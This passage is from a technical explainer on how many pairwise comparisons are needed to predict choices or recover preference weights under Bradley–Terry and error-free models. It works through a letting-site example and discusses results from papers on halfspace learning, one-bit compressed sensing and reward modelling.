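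To see why, suppose the site always shows the same two flats. The first is slightly larger, by an amount g on the 0-to-1 scale, and the second is quieter by the same amount. One possible renter cares only about floor space and another only about quiet. They prefer different flats, each by a utility difference of g, and the analyst has to work out which renter is answering. If the analyst simply goes with the majority of the answers, the number needed depends on g as follows, for logistic errors with s = 0.1:

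| Utility difference g | Chance that the renter picks the better flat | Answers needed for the majority to be right 99 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.80 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.525 | about 2,200 |
| 0.001 | 0.5025 | about 216,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50025 | about 22 million |

In their proof, Ge and colleagues choose a pair so close that η is within exp(−1/ε) of one half, and conclude that the number of comparisons grows exponentially in 1/ε. But the closeness of the pair need not depend on ε. If the better flat wins with probability 1/2 + t, any rule based on n answers picks the wrong flat with probability at least 1/2 − tn for one of the two renters. For any n, the pair can be made close enough that tn is negligible. The site shows only this pair, so picking the wrong flat means a prediction error of 100 per cent.

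So for any ε below 1 and any δ below one half, no finite number of comparisons is enough for every distribution of pairs. The theorem is true, but the problem is worse than it implies. With errors of this kind, prediction in this sense is not learnable unless something limits how close the pairs can be.

### What a misordered near-tie costs

An estimate could still be useful despite this impossibility. A renter who ends up in the worse of two flats with utilities 0.500 and 0.501 loses almost nothing, but the pair counts as a full mistake in the prediction error. A polynomial bound is possible again under other ways of counting mistakes.

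One goal is to predict the renter's actual answers. The true weights mispredict an answer with probability η, and an estimate that misorders the pair does so with probability 1 − η, so misordering raises the probability of error by 1 − 2η. This increase is 0.60 for flats A and B, whose utilities differ by 0.14, and 0.005 for a pair whose utilities differ by 0.001. The excess error of an estimate is the average of this increase over all pairs, with correctly ordered pairs counting as zero.

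*Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) reviews earlier results on this quantity. If the analyst chooses the weights that contradict the fewest recorded answers, the expected excess error is at most a constant times √(m/n) for every distribution of pairs. Keeping the excess error to at most ε with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε² comparisons. For ten features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, again ignoring constants, the formula gives about 5,800 comparisons, twenty times the error-free figure.

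The number of comparisons needed can still grow as 1/ε² even if the renter always answers the same comparison the same way. This can happen when an unrecorded feature, such as a balcony, affects the answers, so that no weights on the recorded features fit all of them. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study labels of this kind in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. They recall a lower bound of order log(1/δ)/ε² for any class in which two candidates can disagree about infinitely many points, as two weight vectors can.

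The other option is to weight each misordered pair by the utility that the renter would lose, |w·Δ|. In the Bradley–Terry model,

1 − 2η = tanh(|w·Δ|/(2s)).

Margins here never exceed 1, and between 0 and 1 the curve lies above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so

|w·Δ| ≤ (1 − 2η)/tanh(1/(2s)).

Average lost utility is therefore at most 2.2 times the excess error if s = 1, and at most about equal to it if s = 0.1. For a fixed s, a bound of order (m + log(1/δ))/ε² also applies to lost utility.

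| What the analyst wants to get right | Order of the number of comparisons that suffices for every distribution of pairs |
|---|---|
| The order of new pairs, from error-free answers | (m + log(1/δ))/ε |
| The order of new pairs, from answers with errors | No finite number |
| New answers, nearly as often as the true weights would | (m + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| The order of new pairs, weighted by lost utility | (m + log(1/δ))/ε² |

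Finding the weights that contradict the fewest answers can take impractically long, but maximum likelihood is easy to compute for the Bradley–Terry model and also limits the utility lost. Zhu and colleagues bounded the root-mean-square error of the estimated utility differences, over the pairs in the data, by a constant times √((m + log(1/δ))/n). An estimate that misorders a pair must be wrong about the pair's utility difference by at least the size of that difference, which is the utility lost by choosing the worse option, so the average loss over all pairs in the data can't exceed the root-mean-square error.

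A cruder solution is to ignore near-ties. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) does this for a fixed list of items. Its guarantee covers only pairs whose utilities differ by at least ε, so closer items may appear in either order.

### When near-ties are rare

An analyst who wants the right order for nearly all pairs has to assume something about the pairs. The strongest assumption is that there are no near-ties, meaning that 1 − 2η is at least some h > 0 for every pair. Massart and Nédélec show that the excess error is then of order m/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor that cannot be removed for halfspaces when answers contain errors. Since every misordered pair adds at least h to the excess error, the prediction error is of order m/(nh²).

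If every pair were at least as clear-cut as flats A and B, h would be 0.60, and errors in the answers would multiply the required number of comparisons by just under 3, ignoring the logarithm. If margins could be as small as 0.01, the factor would be 400.

When features vary continuously, some pairs will be closer than any fixed threshold, but they may be rare. The Tsybakov condition makes this precise. It requires constants A > 0 and α between 0 and 1 such that, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

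probability that η(Δ) ≥ 1/2 − t is at most A·t^(α/(1−α)).

As t shrinks, the condition applies to pairs whose answers are closer to coin tosses, and it requires their share to shrink at a certain rate. When α is near 1, such pairs are very rare. At α = 0, the exponent is zero, so the condition need not exclude anything.

For the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1, we can check the condition directly. The error rate η = 1/(1 + exp(|w·Δ|)) is at least 1/2 − t exactly when

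|w·Δ| ≤ ln((1 + 2t)/(1 − 2t)).

The right-hand side is 0 at t = 0 and ln 3 at t = 1/4, and it curves upwards, so between those points it is at most 4·ln 3·t, or about 4.4t. Suppose the probability density of w·Δ is at most U near zero. The chance that w·Δ lies within 4.4t of zero on either side is then at most 2U × 4.4t, so for t ≤ 1/4

probability that η(Δ) ≥ 1/2 − t is at most about 8.8Ut.

For larger t, the bound 4t still holds because it exceeds the trivial bound of 1. The Tsybakov condition therefore holds with exponent 1, so α = 1/2. With another error scale, the bound is 8.8sUt.

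For example, if floor space, quiet and closeness to work are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the density of w·Δ for the renter with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a maximum value of 1.52. With s = 0.1, at most 13 per cent of pairs have an error rate above 40 per cent, and at most 1.3 per cent have one above 49 per cent.

This is enough for a finite bound on prediction error. A pair is a near-tie if its margin is below ε/(4U). Near-ties make up at most ε/2 of all pairs, so misordering all of them adds at most ε/2 to the prediction error. Any other misordered pair adds an amount of order ε/(sU) to the excess error, as long as ε/U is small compared with s. To keep the prediction error at most ε, it is therefore enough to reduce the excess error to order ε²/(sU). By the general bound for excess error, this takes on the order of m/ε⁴ comparisons for fixed s, U and δ.

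Fewer comparisons are enough if we also record how long people take to answer, because close decisions tend to take longer. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) use this information in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. For any threshold γ, their method requires on the order of m·log(1/δ)/(εγ²) comparisons for a prediction error of at most ε plus the share of pairs with margins below γ. If the density is bounded, γ can be proportional to ε, and the number of comparisons is of order m/ε³.

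Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, assume that difference vectors follow a standard normal distribution and scale the weight vector to length 1. They measure error as the distance between the true and estimated weights, but for normal differences the share of misordered pairs is proportional to the angle between the two weight vectors, so for small errors the result also covers prediction. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is of order ms/ε² when s lies between ε and 1. When s is below ε, it is of order m/ε, the same as for error-free answers, because wrong answers then affect only pairs so close in utility that the target accuracy allows misordering them.

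### Well-behaved distributions

Ge and colleagues' positive result, Theorem 4, relies on an algorithm from *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020). Earlier work had shown that, under the Tsybakov condition, a polynomial number of labelled points is enough for any fixed α. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first algorithm that processes these points in polynomial time.

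Their algorithm tests whether the candidate weights w are wrong. It codes each answer as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by w·Δ. Under the true weights, the expected value of this product is at least zero on any subset of pairs, because each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Under wrong weights, it is negative on the pairs between the two planes. The algorithm searches for a weighting of the pairs that makes the average product negative, and adjusts the candidate weights when it finds one.

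The search works if the distribution of difference vectors is "well-behaved", which places three requirements on it:

- Projected onto any three dimensions, the density never exceeds a constant U, so near-ties are rare.
- The same density is at least a constant L within some distance R of the origin. Any two different planes therefore have some pairs between them.
- Very large differences are exponentially rare in every direction.

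If the distribution is also isotropic, meaning it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, the algorithm needs (m/ε)^O(1/α) comparisons. A feature confined to [0,1] can't have a variance of 1, so in Ge and colleagues' setting the analyst would first have to rescale the difference vectors. Rescaling changes the weights but not the products w·Δ, so the predictions stay the same.

Theorem 4 assumes that the distribution is well-behaved and isotropic, and that the errors satisfy the condition that F⁻¹(x) is at most some polynomial in x for x between 0 and 1/2. Proposition 5 verifies this condition for Bradley–Terry by showing that F⁻¹(x) ≤ 4x − 2. However, the proof needs a limit on the size of F⁻¹(x), which an upper bound does not provide because F⁻¹ is negative on this range. Its size grows without limit as x approaches 0. The conclusion still holds for Bradley–Terry because the Tsybakov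 condition is hard to satisfy only for small t, where the direct calculation gives 8.8Ut.

That calculation uses only an upper bound on the density of w·Δ near zero. The other requirements on the distribution make the algorithm fast and don't affect whether a polynomial number of comparisons is enough.

The density bound can fail in practice. For example, U is very large if a letting site mostly pairs flats in the same building. If a share q of the pairs are practically tied, an analyst who has to guess their order will get about q/2 of all pairs wrong, however many answers they collect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) accordingly names the margin as one of two properties of the data that determine how many comparisons are needed, along with how well the comparisons connect the options.

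*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies a Tsybakov-type condition to the preference data behind language models, requiring that for most prompts people clearly prefer the best reply to any other. It bounds the reward lost by giving the reply with the highest estimated reward. If E is the root-mean-square error of the estimated rewards, the bound is of order E^(2/(3−2α)), where α is larger when preferences are clearer, so clearer preferences give a smaller bound. Even without the condition, the loss on a prompt can't exceed the combined errors in the rewards of two replies, which gives a bound of order E. The paper's bound improves on this only if α is above 1/2, the value that a bounded density gives in the Bradley–Terry model.

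Echenique and colleagues also tested prediction on real choices from an earlier experiment, in which 100 people each chose about 141 times between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. They fitted a logistic model to each person's first 100 choices, with two weights, one for money and one for delay. The model mispredicted 7.5 per cent of the remaining choices on average, or 6.3 per cent when it also used response times. With m = 2 and n = 100, m/n is 2 per cent and √(m/n) is 14 per cent. Both observed rates lie between these values, although they include choices that even the true weights would have mispredicted.

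## When do error-free answers determine the weights?

An analyst can predict a renter's choices perfectly and still have the wrong weights. Prediction error covers only the kinds of pairs that the letting site shows, so weights very different from the renter's have zero error if they give the same choices on those pairs.

### Pairs without a trade-off

Suppose flat C scores 0.3 for floor space, 0.4 for quiet and 0.5 for closeness to work, and flat D scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The difference vector is Δ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.4). The renter with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) prefers D by 0.24, a renter who cares only about quiet prefers it by 0.2, and one who cares only about closeness to work prefers it by 0.4. Every possible renter picks D, because D scores higher on all three attributes, no weight is negative and the weights can't all be zero. The plane w·Δ = 0 therefore doesn't intersect the triangle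 of possible weights, and the answer doesn't rule out any of them.

In Theorem 8, Ge and colleagues use pairs like this to prove that, for some distributions of pairs, no method can estimate the weights from any finite number of error-free answers. In the proof, the site shows only pairs in which the second flat is better on every feature. All renters then give the same answers, so the analyst's estimate can't depend on who is answering. Suppose one renter cares only about floor space and another cares only about quiet. Their weight vectors are √2 apart, so no estimate can be closer than √2/2 to both. For at least one of them, the estimation error is at least √2/2, or about 0.71, with probability at least one half, however many answers the analyst collects. The prediction error is still zero for every possible weight vector.

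The formal statement is slightly too broad because it covers every ε and δ between 0 and 1, where ε applies to the squared distance. With three features, an analyst who always guesses equal weights never has a squared error above 2/3, so ε = 0.7 is achievable without any data. For small tolerances, however, a stronger result holds than the one proved. The triangle has room for 36 weight vectors that are all more than 0.2 apart, and an estimate can be within 0.1 of only one of them. Any method therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/36 for at least one of the 36 renters with these weights.

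In their slides, Ge and colleagues give another example, in which the site always shows the same pair. If the pair is flats A and B from earlier, the first answer leaves 45 per cent of the triangle and later answers remove nothing. The remaining weights can be up to 1.06 apart, even though one answer is enough to predict all the others.

### How much the theorem proves

Ge and colleagues define learnability as requiring a method that works for every distribution of pairs, so one bad distribution rules it out. In their abstract, they claim more broadly that the weights are not learnable "for a large set of data distributions" without strong assumptions. Their proof does cover infinitely many distributions, since it applies whenever one option in every pair is better on every feature. But it does not show that most distributions, or the ones an analyst is likely to meet, have this property.

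Such pairs may be uncommon. If the features are independent and the two flats come from the same continuous distribution, each feature is equally likely to favour either flat. The chance that all m features favour the same flat is then 2^(1−m), which is 25 per cent for three features and 0.2 per cent for ten. This chance is higher if good features tend to occur together, as they might in new buildings.

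A small share of informative pairs is also enough to determine the weights eventually. Suppose that in 99 per cent of pairs one flat is better on every feature, and in the other 1 per cent the difference vectors point in all directions equally often. The analyst then needs about 100 times as many comparisons as if all pairs were informative. Prediction error is a poor measure of progress here. Any two non-negative weight vectors disagree about at most half of the informative pairs, so even arbitrary non-negative weights order at least 99.5 per cent of new pairs correctly.

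### Cutting the version space from every side

The version space is the set of weight vectors that fit every answer, so the analyst has no basis for preferring one of them to another. Ge and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about the answers, estimation succeeds only if the sampled pairs shrink the version space to a small ball around the true weights w.

We can turn this into a condition on the distribution of pairs. Let q be the smallest prediction error among all weight vectors at distance ε from w. If q is zero, some weight vector at that distance predicts the same answer as w for every pair the site will ever show, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two.

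If q is positive, good prediction does imply good weights. Suppose we move away from w in a straight line. Once a plane lies between w and our position, it also lies between w and every point further along the line, so the prediction error never falls as we move outwards. Any weights with prediction error below q must therefore lie within ε of w. The bound for prediction applies with q in place of the tolerated prediction error, and on the order of

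(m + log(1/δ))/q

comparisons are enough to estimate the weights to within ε. The condition has to hold in every direction away from w, because a single direction that no plane cuts across leaves a whole line of possible weights.

For example, suppose all the flats on the site are in one street, equally close to work. Then the third component of Δ is always zero, and every plane passes through the corner of the triangle that represents a renter who cares only about closeness to work. The analyst eventually learns from the answers that floor space matters 5/3 times as much as quiet. But every point on the 1.24-long segment from that corner through w to the opposite edge is still consistent with the answers. The analyst can therefore rank all the flats in the street but knows nothing about how much the renter values a shorter commute.

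Even when the pairs involve trade-offs between all the features, the answers may not determine the weights if there are only a few kinds of pairs. Suppose the three features are a balcony, a lift and a garden, each of which a flat either has or lacks. The entries of Δ are then 1, 0 or −1, so only six different lines cross the triangle, cutting it into 12 pieces. However many comparisons are made, the answers can reveal only the order of the three weights and whether the largest exceeds the other two combined.

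*One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) gives an example of this kind in which every entry of Δ is 1 or −1, each with equal probability. A renter who cares only about balconies always gives the same answers as one with weights (2/3, 1/3, 0), because for the second renter the difference in lifts can't outweigh the difference in balconies. Their weight vectors are 0.47 apart. Adding more features of the same kind doesn't separate these two renters.

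The problem is less severe for weights spread over many features. *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (2012) shows that such weights can be recovered accurately for a wide class of distributions, including this one. However, according to *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2018), the condition for an error of ρ is that no entry of the weight vector exceeds ρ⁴ when the vector is scaled to length 1, unless the distribution is already extremely close to Gaussian. For ρ = 0.1 this limit is 0.0001, which requires at least 100 million features.

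### From misordered pairs to angles

The simplest favourable case is one in which difference vectors point in all directions equally often. Take the true and the estimated weight vectors, with an angle θ between them, and project every difference vector onto the flat surface that contains both. The projections also point in all directions equally often. The two weight vectors disagree about a pair when its projection falls into one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so

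share of misordered pairs = θ/π.

If 1 per cent of pairs are misordered, the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors is 1.8 degrees. For the renter with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), this is an estimation error of about 0.02. A small angle also means that few pairs are misordered, so for these pairs predicting well and estimating the weights well are the same task.

Real features rarely vary so evenly, but a weaker link between prediction error and angle holds for many more distributions. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) studies distributions whose density has a concave logarithm, including the Gaussian and the uniform distribution over any convex set. If such a distribution is also isotropic, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, the prediction error is at least a constant times the angle θ, with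 the same constant for all these distributions and any number of features. The paper also shows that on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons are enough for prediction with any weights that fit all the answers, not only those that a support vector machine picks, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the isotropic case, the same order of comparisons therefore gives an angle of order ε.

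Their proof also explains the factor 1/ε. Suppose the answers so far have confined the weights to within an angle α of the truth. The current estimate then rarely misorders pairs whose estimated margin is well above α, so nearly all the remaining error comes from a narrow band of pairs with smaller estimated margins. Halving the error takes on the order of m + log(1/δ) answers about pairs in the band. But only a share of order α of all pairs falls in the band, so an analyst who cannot choose the pairs needs about (m + log(1/δ))/α comparisons to get that many answers. Each halving takes about twice as many comparisons as the one before, so the last one accounts for about half the total.

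If flats vary independently and uniformly on each feature, and the site pairs them at random, the difference vectors have a log-concave distribution with mean zero. The mean-zero assumption is essential. If every entry of Δ were instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the distribution would still be log-concave, but every pair would have one flat that is better on every feature, as in Theorem 8. Randomly swapping the two flats in each pair would bring the mean to zero without making the answers any more informative, but the difference vectors would then fill two separate cubes, so their distribution would no longer be log-concave.

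The guarantee for prediction doesn't require equal variance in every direction, because rescaling the features leaves the predictions unchanged. But the error in the weights does depend on how much each feature varies. If the flats differ a tenth as much in closeness to work as in the other two features, the same prediction error allows an error up to about ten times as large in the weight on closeness. If closeness doesn't vary at all, as in the single-street example, the answers can't determine its weight.

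### Weights that are mostly zero

Engineers face the same mathematical problem, which they call one-bit compressed sensing, when a sensor records only whether each measurement of a signal is positive or negative. The signal corresponds to w, each random measurement vector to Δ, and each recorded sign to an error-free answer. The signals of interest are usually sparse, meaning only k of their m entries are non-zero. For example, a renter who cares about only 5 of the 1,000 features in a database has sparse weights. Engineers set the scale by fixing the length of w at 1.

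Jacques, Laska and colleagues (2011), in *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors*, first derive a limit that holds for every choice of pairs fixed in advance. For a given set of k features, n planes through the origin cut the space of weights into at most 2ᵏ·C(n, k) cells, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k planes out of n. If there are too few cells to cover all the possible weights finely, some cell must be large. The error for some weight vector is therefore at least

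k/(2en + 2k^(3/2)),

where e is 2.718. With ten non-zero weights and 1,000 comparisons, this is 0.0018. Doubling the number of comparisons roughly halves the limit, so a fixed set of pairs can't make the error fall faster than 1/n.

They then show that Gaussian difference vectors come close to this limit. If

n ≥ (2/ε)·(2k ln m + 4k ln(17/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, any two k-sparse weight vectors that give the same n answers are within ε of each other. For 5 relevant features out of 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 3,500 comparisons. Putting k = 1,000 into the same formula gives about 690,000. The guarantee covers all sparse weight vectors at once, so one fixed questionnaire works for every renter with sparse weights. *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* (2011) proves a similar geometric result for other sets of candidate weights: with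 enough planes in uniformly random positions, every piece that they cut from the set has a small diameter.

These guarantees show that the answers contain enough information, but finding the sparsest weights that fit them can take impractically long. Plan and Vershynin replace the search with a linear program that chooses the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit all the answers and have an average margin of 1. For Gaussian difference vectors, the average margin is proportional to the length of the weight vector, so fixing the average margin restricts the choice to vectors of equal length. Among these, the vectors with the smallest sum of absolute values have most of their weight on a few features.

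For a fixed accuracy, the program needs on the order of k·log²(m/k) comparisons, but the number its guarantee requires grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving the error ε multiplies that number by 32. Plan and Vershynin expected a better analysis to improve this. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) reduced the dependence on m and k to k·log(m/k) with a different program, which also tolerates random errors in the answers. *NBIHT* (2020) later showed that the error of a fast iterative method decays at the optimal rate in n, once n is large enough.

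### Why the error can fall as 1/n

In most statistical problems, the error of an estimate falls as 1/√n, because the estimate is a kind of average. With error-free comparisons it can fall faster, because each comparison sets a hard limit on the parameter and only the tightest limits matter. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) illustrate this in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*. Restated in terms of wine, their example is an ideal-point model with one feature, sweetness, which is normally distributed across wines around the taster's ideal θ with variance 1. The version space is the interval between the nearest midpoint of a compared pair below θ and the nearest one above.

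The midpoints have a density of 0.56 at θ, so with n midpoints the nearest one on each side is about 1.8/n away on average. The analyst could also ignore the answers and estimate θ as the average sweetness of all 2n wines.

| Pairs | Average length of the interval that fits all answers | Standard error of the average sweetness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.00035 | 0.0071 |

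Jourdan and colleagues extend this to several dimensions under three conditions. Every other parameter value must disagree with the true one on some share of the pairs, and the pairs must limit the error in every direction. The density of these limits must also be positive right next to the true value, so that new comparisons keep cutting the version space with planes closer to that value. For a Gaussian mean in d dimensions, every parameter that fits all the answers has an error of order d^(3/2)/n, up to logarithms, once n is much larger than d². They prove a lower bound of order d/n, so the best dependence on d is still open.

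Their conditions fail for families of distributions in which all parameters imply the same preferences. For example, if the item with the higher probability density is preferred and the density is exponential, the smaller value is preferred whatever the parameter. The comparisons then give no information about the parameter, just as pairs in which one flat is better on every feature give none about the weights.

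The estimation method also matters. Jourdan and colleagues show that a logistic model with a fixed error scale, fitted to the samples and the error-free answers together, improves only at the 1/√n rate, because the fitted parameter may contradict some of the answers. Picking an arbitrary parameter that fits all the answers gives the 1/n rate, but in their simulations with 20 dimensions it performed badly when there were few pairs. They got the best results by choosing the parameter that made the samples most probable among those that fit all the answers. For Gaussian distributions, they prove that this method is never worse than using the samples alone.

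This set-up assumes that the distribution of the options depends on the same unknown parameter as the preferences. The assumption holds for the wines, because the sweetness of those on offer is evidence of the taster's ideal, but it need not hold for a letting site, where the flats listed may be unrelated to any one renter's weights. Jourdan and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for preference data collected from a fixed set of pairs. They suggest that it describes the limit of a process in which developers repeatedly train a language model on preferences between its own latest replies.

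The fast rate also depends on near-ties, the pairs people are most likely to get wrong. After 10,000 comparisons of wines, the two midpoints that bound θ are typically less than 0.0002 away from it, and the utilities of the wines in those pairs differ by about 0.0002. In a Bradley–Terry model with s = 1, the taster would order such a pair correctly 50.005 per cent of the time. A single wrong answer excludes the true value from the version space.

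## How can errors in the answers help to recover the weights?

If one flat is better than another on every feature, an error-free answer reveals nothing about the weights, because every renter would choose the better flat. A renter who makes errors sometimes chooses the worse one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of these errors depends on the margin w·Δ, so an analyst who knows the formula can infer the margin from the frequency.

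### What the frequency of an answer reveals

Suppose a pair has Δ = (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and the error scale is s = 1. For the renter with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), w·Δ = 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.19, so this renter picks the better flat with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.19)), or 54.7 per cent. A renter who cares only about quiet would pick it 52.5 per cent of the time, and one who cares only about closeness to work would pick it 57.4 per cent of the time.

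After n independent answers to the same comparison, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.248/n). The logistic curve has a slope of 0.248 at this point, so the standard error of w·Δ is about 2/√n. About 1,600 answers reduce it to 0.05. The estimate is still crude, because w·Δ can only lie between 0.1 and 0.3 for this pair.

If the analyst knew w·Δ exactly, the weights would have to lie on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.1, which crosses the triangle of possible weights from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0, 0.55, 0.45). The earlier flats C and D, with Δ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.4) and a utility difference of 0.24, give a second line, w₃ = 0.2. The two lines meet at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so two pairs, each with one flat better on every feature, determine the weights.

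Recovering the weights from errors takes many answers. An error of 0.05 in the first margin changes the 1.1 in the equation by 0.5. With 1,600 answers about each pair, the typical error in the weights would be 0.94, which is larger than the error from always guessing equal weights. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 142,000 answers about each pair.

Larger errors don't always make the margin easier to measure. The next table shows how many answers about the first pair it takes to estimate w·Δ with a standard error of 0.01, if the analyst knows s.

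| Error scale s | Chance that the renter picks the better flat | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.547 | 40,400 |
| 0.3 | 0.653 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.870 | 880 |
| 0.08 | 0.915 | 820 |
| 0.03 | 0.998 | 5,100 |
| 0.02 | 0.99993 | 53,400 |

The answers are nearly coin tosses when s is large. If s is small, the renter rarely errs, so the analyst needs many answers to collect enough of the wrong ones, which reveal the margin. For any single pair, the number of answers needed to estimate the margin is lowest when the renter picks the worse option about 8 per cent of the time.

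The calculation requires each answer to be a new random draw, so asking about the same pair again doesn't help if the errors come from unrecorded features, such as a balcony. In practice, analysts ask about many different pairs once each and combine the answers, which avoids this problem as long as the errors are unrelated to the recorded features.

### Combining the answers by maximum likelihood

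The usual way to combine the answers is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make those answers most probable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of that probability is a concave function of the weights, so a numerical method that keeps increasing it can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. At the maximum, the total floor space of the flats the renter chose equals the total the fitted model predicts, and the same is true of every other feature.

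Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues is the full version of the bound that earlier limited the average lost utility. Write ŵ for the estimated weights and Σ for the difference covariance, the average of ΔΔᵀ over the compared pairs. With s = 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w)) ≤ C·√((m + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the utility differences of the pairs that people compared. On the right, C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible range of utility differences. If no difference exceeds R, then

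γ = 1/(2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)).

Zhu and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most L and weight vectors have length at most B. Their lemma sets R = LB, but two utilities between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB, and their proof uses this larger value.

The proof compares the log-likelihood's slope at the true weights with its curvature. The slope would be zero if every answer came up exactly as often as expected, but random variation in the answers changes it by an amount of order √((m + log(1/δ))/n), measured relative to Σ. The log-likelihood also curves downwards by at least γ·vᵀΣv in any direction v. The estimate can therefore move away from the true weights only until the curvature outweighs the slope, a distance of at most the slope divided by γ.

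In the lemma, the compared pairs are fixed and only the answers are random. The same flat can therefore appear in many pairs, as long as the errors are independent.

Some data sets contain rankings of K options, such as four replies to one prompt. Developers can split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for this method, but n is then the number of rankings, so a ranking of four replies adds only one to n even though it gives six pairs. In large samples, maximising the probability of the whole ranking estimates the weights with a smaller variance than splitting it into pairs.

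### From utility differences to weights

The lemma limits the error in utility differences between compared options. To limit the error in the weights, we need to know how well the pairs tested each direction. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, then vᵀΣv is at least λ_min times the squared length of v, whatever v is. Ge and colleagues use this to obtain

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ C·√((m + log(1/δ))/(γ²λ_min n)),

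so on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/(γ²λ_min ε²) comparisons are enough for an estimation error of ε. Halving all the feature differences divides λ_min by four and multiplies this number by four. If a letting site only pairs very similar flats, λ_min is close to zero and the bound is useless.

When all the flats stand in one street, closeness to work never varies and λ_min is zero. Zhu and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small number λ to every eigenvalue of Σ, which adds λB² under the square root on the right. In a direction in which no pair of flats differs, the bound then limits the error only to a constant times B, the maximum length they assumed for the weights.

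In the tabular setting, where each wine has its own feature, Σ is the Laplacian matrix L of the comparison graph, and λ₂ replaces λ_min when the scores must sum to zero. The eigenvalues of L sum to 2, so λ₂ is at most 2/(N − 1) for N wines, and this bound shrinks as the list grows. With known features, λ_min depends on how much the features vary, not on the number of flats.

### A count for uniform features

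For large n, statisticians can replace the bound with an estimate of the actual error. The Fisher information measures how much one comparison reveals about the weights on average. In the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1, it is the matrix

I = average of p(1 − p)·ΔΔᵀ,

where p is the probability of preferring the second option. According to Zhu and colleagues, the errors in the estimated weights are then approximately normal with mean zero and covariance I⁻¹/n.

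Suppose the features of each flat are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the site pairs flats at random. Each feature has a variance of 1/12, so each entry of Δ has a variance of 1/6. Different entries are uncorrelated, so Σ has 1/6 in every place on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the weights sum to 1, w·Δ lies between −1 and 1, where p(1 − p) is between 0.197 and 0.25. Taking it as 1/4 gives an information of 1/24 about each weight, so each estimated weight has a variance of about 24/n. The expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights is m times this, and setting it equal to ε² gives

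n ≈ 24m/ε².

For ten features and ε = 0.1, this is 24,000 comparisons. The weights sum to 1, which removes one unknown and reduces the number to 21,600.

If one flat in every pair is better on every feature, and each entry of Δ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then Σ has 1/3 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere. The relevant eigenvalue is 1/12 for any change to the weights that keeps their sum at 1. This is half the value for random pairs, so with Bradley–Terry errors and s = 1 the analyst needs roughly twice as many comparisons. If the answers had no errors, the analyst would learn nothing about the weights from such pairs. The two pairs in the earlier example were so uninformative because their difference vectors point in nearly the same direction.

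### Does the number grow exponentially with the range of utilities?

The factor 1/γ² in Lemma 3.1 rises very quickly with R, the largest possible utility difference in units of s.

| R | Chance that the better option wins at this difference | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 485 million |

Judging by the Fisher information, consistent renters are easier to learn from. If s falls from 1 to 0.1, the number of comparisons required for a renter who weights ten uniform features equally falls from about 24,000 to about 300. The table, taken at face value, suggests that consistent renters are much harder to learn from, because the same change in s turns a largest difference of 1 into R = 10. Even after allowing for the change of units, the number of comparisons that the lemma guarantees to be enough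 rises by a factor of nearly 190,000.

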